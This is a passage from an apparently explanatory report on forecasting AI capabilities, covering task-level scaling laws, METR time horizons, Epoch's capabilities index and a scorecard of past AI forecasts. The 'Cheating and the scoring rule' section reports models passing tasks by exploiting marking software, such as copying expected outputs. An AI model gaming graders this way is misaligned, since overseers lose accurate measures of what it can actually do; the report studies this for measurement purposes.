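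He proposes defining the claims clearly and running tests that can distinguish between them, which seems right. But some of his evidence is old. He cites experiments in which models failed at planning problems once researchers renamed the objects, and those models are from 2024 or earlier. The distinction between tasks and internal capacities also matters less for some decisions. If a model reliably completes a dangerous task, a government has to respond even if nothing new has developed inside the model.

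### Predicting task scores directly

The usual way to forecast a task score has two stages. The forecaster predicts the loss from the planned computing power and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, tried leaving out the loss. They carried out 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion weights and up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted a simple formula to each of 12 benchmarks:

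−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is the computing power used in training. A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If ten times more computing power halves the left-hand side, a score of 6% becomes 25%, and further tenfold increases take it to 50%, 71% and 84%. The score rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off near 100%.

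This form suits the 20-step example because the logarithm of p^20 is 20 times the logarithm of p. If the error per step follows such a curve, success on the whole task does too. Krajewski and colleagues do not offer this as the explanation for why the formula works, which they say remains an open question.

To test the formula, they fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was about half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on mathematics word problems. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and between 4.4 and 4.7 for two-stage methods. The researchers attribute the two-stage methods' larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss, which carry over into the predicted score and can grow in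 the process.

The formula predicts well only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained another set of models on web pages alone, those models did no better than chance at mathematics and programming, so a law for one mixture of text may not hold for another. The formula is also reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which differs from task to task. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores are mostly noise. This is a serious gap for security, because the dangerous ability that a government most wants to foresee may be one at which every small model still fails, leaving no useful scores to extrapolate from.

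Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of task-level scaling laws extrapolate reliably. That finding is compatible with the result on the 12 benchmarks if those benchmarks, all popular and well understood, are easier to predict than most tasks.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict scores instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, in which the language models had between 90 million and 1 billion weights. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts how the scores will change over the rest. Across 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve that links loss to score. The curve had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers supplied it with the true later losses, which a forecaster would not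 have. The network also did better than the curve on models of up to 12 billion weights. The ranges it gave were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time.

An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of only 3.9, presumably because models this small do not differ much on a hard exam. The S-shaped curve's error was 3.6. All the tasks were also multiple choice. And because the method needs data from the first fifth of a training run, a developer can use it to predict how the run is likely to end, but it is no help to a government that wants to assess a model before its training begins.

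Patel and colleagues looked for a signal that would appear before a model gives its first correct answer. Even if a model cannot solve a problem, it may assign high probability to the right steps when they appear in a written solution. The researchers therefore measured how closely each of their 18 models' predictions matched the text of solutions written by stronger models. They combined 80 such measures into a ranking, using four benchmarks to set the weights and the other two to test the result. The average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss. They also report that such measures can forecast scores across an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

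This is the most promising way so far to deal with scores that are all zero, but it would be awkward to use for dangerous tasks. Someone would first have to write expert solutions, which would themselves be sensitive. A ranking also shows only which of two models is better, and both may be harmless or both dangerous.

### Equal computing power, unequal ability

Two models with the same pre-training can differ widely in capability after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using scores from about 5,000 published models and about 2,400 more that they tested themselves. Many of these models were adapted from the same pre-trained model, so they had the same pre-training compute and their scores differ because of what developers did afterwards.

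In an extreme case, one adaptation of the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next-best adaptations scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated results like this can come from leaked questions or from training aimed at the benchmark. The second explanation is plausible because the adaptation's name includes "Benchmaxx".

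To keep such outliers from dominating, they estimated a boundary for each benchmark, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training stay below. For models with 10^24 arithmetic operations of pre-training, more than one and a half times Gopher's total, the boundary was 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions. They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

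Post-training seems to explain much of this pattern. It raised scores most in mathematics and instruction-following, and much less on tests of knowledge. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated boundary in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast of mathematics scores based only on model size would have been badly wrong within a few years.

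The stability of the boundaries is only partly reassuring. If 4% of new models exceed a boundary that only 2% should exceed, the error is just two percentage points, but twice as many models as expected are above the boundary. A security agency would most want to know about those models. The check also covered only amounts of computing power that were already in the earlier data, so it is evidence that the relationship lasts from one period to the next, but much weaker evidence about models larger than any in the sample.

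### What the fitted laws leave out

Most models in these studies are far smaller than today's frontier models. Krajewski and colleagues' largest run used about a fourteenth as much computing power as Gopher, a model from 2021. Zhang and colleagues examined some closed frontier models, but only in side analyses. For those whose computing power is known, an S-shaped boundary described scores on graduate-level science questions about as well as a more flexible curve did. OpenAI did forecast results for GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, but this was a developer's forecast for its own model and covered one set of programming problems.

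The tasks are not close to security work either. Competition programming and graduate-level science are the closest, but none of the benchmarks described here tests whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work or break into a defended network. The same regularities might hold for such tasks, but these studies provide no evidence either way.

These scaling laws also omit reinforcement learning, including post-training that rewards correct answers. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has terms only for model size and the amount of training text. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only pre-trained models, and warn that later training may require a different formula. In Zhang and colleagues' data, post-training appears as a spread between models and a shifting boundary in mathematics. Forecasters can measure both after the models are released, but cannot calculate them beforehand from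 the pre-training budget.

Scaling laws only partly cover the extra computing time a model uses when answering. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems, and predicted how often at least one attempt would succeed with an average error of 2.8 points. Without further training, a model that completes the 20-step calibration 12% of the time has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The user still has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy if software can test the answer but hard for a trainee with ten different calibrations.

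The formula for repeated attempts does not cover extra time spent on a single attempt, such as time for checking intermediate steps. If such checking raised accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99, a model with the same weights would go from failing most of the 20-step calibrations to completing most of them.

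## Trends in benchmark scores and task length

Scaling laws base forecasts on what goes into a model. Forecasters can instead plot what each new model can do against its release date and extend the line, without considering how developers built the models. The line includes the effects of post-training, tools and extra computing time, which the fitted laws mostly leave out. But it doesn't explain why the trend should continue, and the method needs a measure on which models won't reach the top score within a year or two. Two organisations maintain such measures. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index.

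### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, the staff use expert estimates or the times from quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each model then attempts every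 task six times, and METR records which attempts succeed.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It gives the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and b = 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task, 33% for a four-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

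The horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a freelancer than for someone who knows the software well.

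### The measured values

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced the current version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. The staff re-estimated 14 of the 33 models they had measured before, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. These are METR's main values on the new version:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
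| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a step that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and the first four rows of the table predate it. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is much smaller than the growth from row to row.

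METR's January estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend line begins. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, it would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. If those times were off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect how quickly they double. ErnestScribbler could not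 test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

### From twelve hours to a working month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the time until it reaches a target is

t = D × log₂(target/current)

where D is the doubling time. METR's 2025 paper predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, which is about 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that takes:

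- about 11 months at 89 days per doubling, which gives January 2027
- about 16 months at 131 days, which gives June 2027
- about 24 months at 196 days, which gives February 2028

All three forecasts use the same starting value, the same target and an exponential curve. The choice of fitting period alone moves the predicted date by more than a year.

The 89-day figure comes from the period when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and a forecaster who thinks this changed the pace of progress should ignore the older data. But *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of developers' spending on computing power. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of training, but after that it can grow only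 about as fast as the total budget. If the prediction is right, the recent rate is real but temporary, and the middle figure may be the best guide.

The starting horizon is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy". At 89 days per doubling, a true horizon of 66 hours would reach a working month in about 4 months, and a true horizon of 5 hours would take about 15. At 196 days per doubling, they would take about 9 and 33 months.

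Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back further. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance. As a rough estimate, the formula with b = 1 implies that a model needs two more doublings before it completes month-long tasks 80% of the time, which adds about 6 months at the fast rate and 13 at the slow one. Reliability of 99% is much further away, since a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of only about seven minutes. METR has not measured horizons at 99%, because that would require many more very short tasks. It finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, so Marcus's objection mainly affects estimates of when models will reach a useful level, and gives little reason to doubt that horizons are growing.

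The same proportional increase in task length may also not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may explain part of the rapid growth in time horizons in the middle of the series. All frontier models are now far beyond it, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating a slope that includes it.

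### How Epoch joins many benchmarks

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch's index covers more subjects, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe in detail. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is larger for a benchmark whose questions are similarly hard, because a small improvement takes a model from getting most questions wrong to getting most right.

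The water-testing college shows how this connects tests when few models have taken both. Suppose the college has an old exam and a new one, both with α = 1. An early model took only the old exam, a recent model took only the new one, and each scored 50%. These scores cannot be compared directly, but a third model took both exams and scored 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. According to the formula, the third model is two units above the old exam's difficulty and one unit below the new exam's. The new exam is therefore three units harder, and the recent model is three units more capable than the early one.

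Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. They set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They calculated the capabilities without using release dates, so the method does not force the trend to be a straight line.

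The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with larger numbers. GPT-4 scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored 142.3, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster could have used the trend. Using only data available at the start of September 2024, they extended the trend by a year and found that it slightly underestimated progress. They chose the most unfavourable date they could, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging given such a change in method, but this is a single test, and the researchers already knew the outcome.

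The paper's forecast from late 2025 has also been a little low so far. The forecast was for a rise of 0.55 units a year, which is roughly 13 points on the index, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart in the paper and about 24 points apart in the index. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year.

A forecaster who had used only recent data would have come closer. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to change slope once, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units (about 16 points) a year. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three separate measures, which makes a false alarm less likely. But those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can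 reward correct answers directly, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

The newest claim of acceleration covers only Anthropic's models. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported in November 2026 that its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The result included unreleased models, which may be why the public index shows no comparable jump.

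METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own serious reservations: the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company said the material could have helped competitors. The finding is a good reason to watch for a steeper trend but is not yet strong enough to justify including one in a forecast.

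### Exponential growth or an approaching plateau

An exponential trend in the time horizon cannot continue forever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential. A logistic curve is 5% below the exponential it started on when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 20% below when it reaches 20%. The upper end of METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, so a gap of 20% would be too small to detect.

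Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. They used the 15 models METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the models' time horizons. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

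Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's. This comparison favours them, as they acknowledge, because they fitted the horizons directly while METR fitted the logarithms. A direct fit depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons are far larger than the rest. METR rejects S-shaped curves because it sees no sign of a slowdown in the data, and without one, tiny changes in the early points can produce very different ceilings.

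Later results have refuted the single logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes on the version of METR's test then in use, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours within weeks of the paper's publication, and Mythos Preview measured 16 or more. The newer version of the test gives higher values (214 minutes for GPT-5), but the difference is too small to reconcile the curve with these results.

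The researchers' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is what the newer training adds. γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. Each ability follows its own S-shaped curve, and if one starts rising as the other levels off, their product can look exponential for years. The fitted inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so the long task horizons of early 2026 are not evidence against the combined forecast.

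In the model, an S-shaped curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the two abilities together could raise the horizon by less than a factor of four after June 2026. METR's older tasks could not show whether models have exceeded that limit, because they give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR therefore added much longer tasks in an update of 20 November 2026 and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch's index also rose up to September without a plateau.

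So far the evidence favours continued growth, though it covers only a few months after the two forecasts diverge. Ge and his co-authors wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and never claimed that their own was rigorous. They also accept that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could sustain growth. Their model is most useful for raising the question of how often such breakthroughs will come.

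### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% to estimate that length. For a model that solves almost all the tasks, one more success or failure on those five can change the estimate by many hours.

New benchmark tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The best models may have improved again by the time the results are in. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

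### Cheating and the scoring rule

Sometimes a model passes a task by exploiting the marking software without doing the work, for example by finding the expected output and copying it. METR uses software to search for such attempts and has people review the suspicious ones, but the estimated horizon still depends on how it counts them. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheated attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

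METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest of METR's rates. The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model can build working software should count it as failure. A security analyst may care more that the model found a weakness in the marking system, but a time horizon is a poor measure of that ability.

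### The same model with different equipment

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. To take part, a model needs a *harness*, the software that passes it information, stores a record of earlier steps and carries out its moves. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier steps.

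Both scores are useful, as are low- and high-elicitation forecasts, and the foundation uses the lower score to compare developers. But the best model had scored only 0.5% in March, and a chart connecting that score to the 99.9% would make the effect of better software look like progress in the model.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even a perfectly measured horizon may be a poor guide to how models perform on ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human sample is small and biased. METR agrees about the tasks, which have clear instructions and criteria that software can check. They involve no other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests graded it.

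In November 2026 the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with horizons in real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He calculated that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons estimated from index scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Converting index scores into horizons adds error, and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides being messier.

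A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecast by about 15 months, or five doublings at 89 days each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that slower growth continues, no fixed delay would correct the forecast.

METR's November update also found that models did poorly on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore best evidence about work that resembles the test tasks, which have clear goals and results that software can check. Some hacking tasks fit this description much better than planning a laboratory experiment does, and the AI Security Institute estimates time horizons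 for cyber operations in a similar way.

### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support his planned analysis. He then audited the data as of 12 August 2026, using a selection of 62 AI systems.

He wanted to relate time horizons to the computing power used in training. Estimates of computing power existed for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only 7 systems had both. The METR horizons in his sample were all for closed models, whose developers mostly keep their computing power secret. All 35 openly downloadable models had an estimate of computing power but no METR horizon. A forecaster who knows next year's computing budgets therefore has very little public data for converting them into a time horizon.

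Costa also checked whether the old and new versions of METR's test use the same scale. Across seven models that METR had measured on both, one doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, a doubling time of 120 days on the old version would become about 100 days on the new one without any change in the models. METR stated that most new values lay within the old margins of error, which is compatible with a consistent stretch in the scale because those margins are wide. However, the estimate rests on only seven models, and Costa's calculation treats the old values as exact.

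Of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon programme. They share tasks, human testers and statistical methods, so a flaw in any of these could affect all 52. The points fall on a smooth line, but this is weaker confirmation than 52 independent experiments would give, because the measurements are much closer to one long experiment. The percentages apply only to Costa's selection, which he chose partly because it had the records he needed.

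Costa asks forecasters to state the test version, equipment and sources behind each date, and evaluators to run more of the same models on successive versions of the test. He estimates that METR would need about 31 shared models, instead of seven, to reliably detect a 10% stretch in the scale.

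## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many AI forecasts can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. They have also expected too much of models in some areas, notably in helping beginners in a laboratory.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast has to specify what would count as a yes, and by when. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes Elon Musk's remark that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure". The remark gives a deadline but doesn't define superintelligence, so people could still disagree in 2027 about whether it came true. Another prediction in the collection was that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, would reach 75% by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the prediction was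 wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

(q − x)²

Here q is the probability the forecaster reported, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it 30% scores 0.49 and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

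A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast probability was right, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many questions, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time.

A handful of questions is too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for five unrelated questions, and exactly four of the ranges contain the true answer. A calibrated forecaster would get this result 41% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose 80% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time, would get it 26% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes the two.

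Scores on different AI benchmarks are closely correlated, because one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together. If n results have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Asking more forecasters does not solve this problem, because the same new model can surprise all of them.

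### The record since 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised one of the first contests in forecasting AI progress. In August 2021 his group offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

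In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says those records are mostly in geopolitics. It describes a standing panel that the institute launched in June 2025, in which 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer the same questions as superforecasters.

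Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the coming year. In April 2025, a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress becomes extremely fast.

The table shows some of these groups' forecasts, with two from studies of biological risk. Each forecast is the group's median unless otherwise noted.

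| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best score on MATH (contest mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognising images altered to fool a model, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower | too high |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | happened in July 2025 | too low |
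| AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | too low |
| AI Digest survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
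| AI Digest survey | Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |
| *AI 2027* authors, April 2025 | Pace of progress in 2025 | the scenario's pace | about 65% of it, by their own grading | too fast |
| Biosecurity study, winter 2024–25 | When a model matches a top team on a virology test | after 2030 | April 2025 | too late |
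| Laboratory trial forecasts, 2025 | Novices with language models who complete three core tasks | 27% | 5.2% | too high |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming contests), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | too low |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Best 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 h 6 min already reached in May | probably too low |

The best-known miss was on the MATH benchmark. The best model scored 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters predicted 12.7% by the deadline, which Steinhardt thought implied a lot of progress. On the day of the deadline, Minerva's developers published its score of 50.3%. The record was still about 7% a day earlier, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had fallen then.

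Minerva's result was still surprising. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, and Minerva reached that level four years early. The Hypermind forecasters' error was partly excusable because the platform's software limited how wide a range they could enter.

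Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the June 2023 results with forecasts he had registered a year earlier. The true scores fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The forecasting platform Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

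He also checked his reasoning, since a forecast can be right by luck. He identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more text. There was also a dispute about the rules when the deadline passed. The official MATH result was 69.6%, but soon afterwards a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs reached 84.3%. The benchmark's designers had assumed that nobody would use a calculator, but the Metaculus question may not have included that restriction.

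The institute's panel has made similar errors more recently. Soon after its survey on programming contests closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, more than twice the panel's median forecast for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel disagreed considerably, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

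The time-horizon forecast has not resolved, but it already looks low, because it would be right only if progress almost stopped in May. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to the forecast 3.4 hours takes about 0.13 doublings, which is 12 days at the fastest of METR's estimated rates and 26 days at the slowest. More than seven months of the year remained.

### Errors in both directions within one year

The AI Digest survey is useful because the same people answered many questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the answers and some respondents' reasons for them.

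The respondents' benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Their overall forecast for FrontierMath was close to the result, but individual forecasts depended on when they were made. Just before 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

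The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an old figure. It put annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct figure.

Respondents could add 80% ranges to their forecasts, and about a third did. The true value fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over seven questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but the questions are few and related. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than the rest.

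One survey question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were at persuasion. It could not be answered because the company removed that category from its risk framework in April 2025.

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That half did no better at predicting the next year's benchmark scores than those who expected it later (the difference was small and not statistically significant).

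*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Futures Project, the organisation that produced it, estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, an event 24 months into the scenario would take about 37 months. The organisation's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports on its members' answers to the AI Digest survey. Two members' least accurate forecasts were for a benchmark of machine-learning research, and a third member's was for SWE-bench Verified. All three had expected faster progress than occurred.

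### The biosecurity study of July 2025

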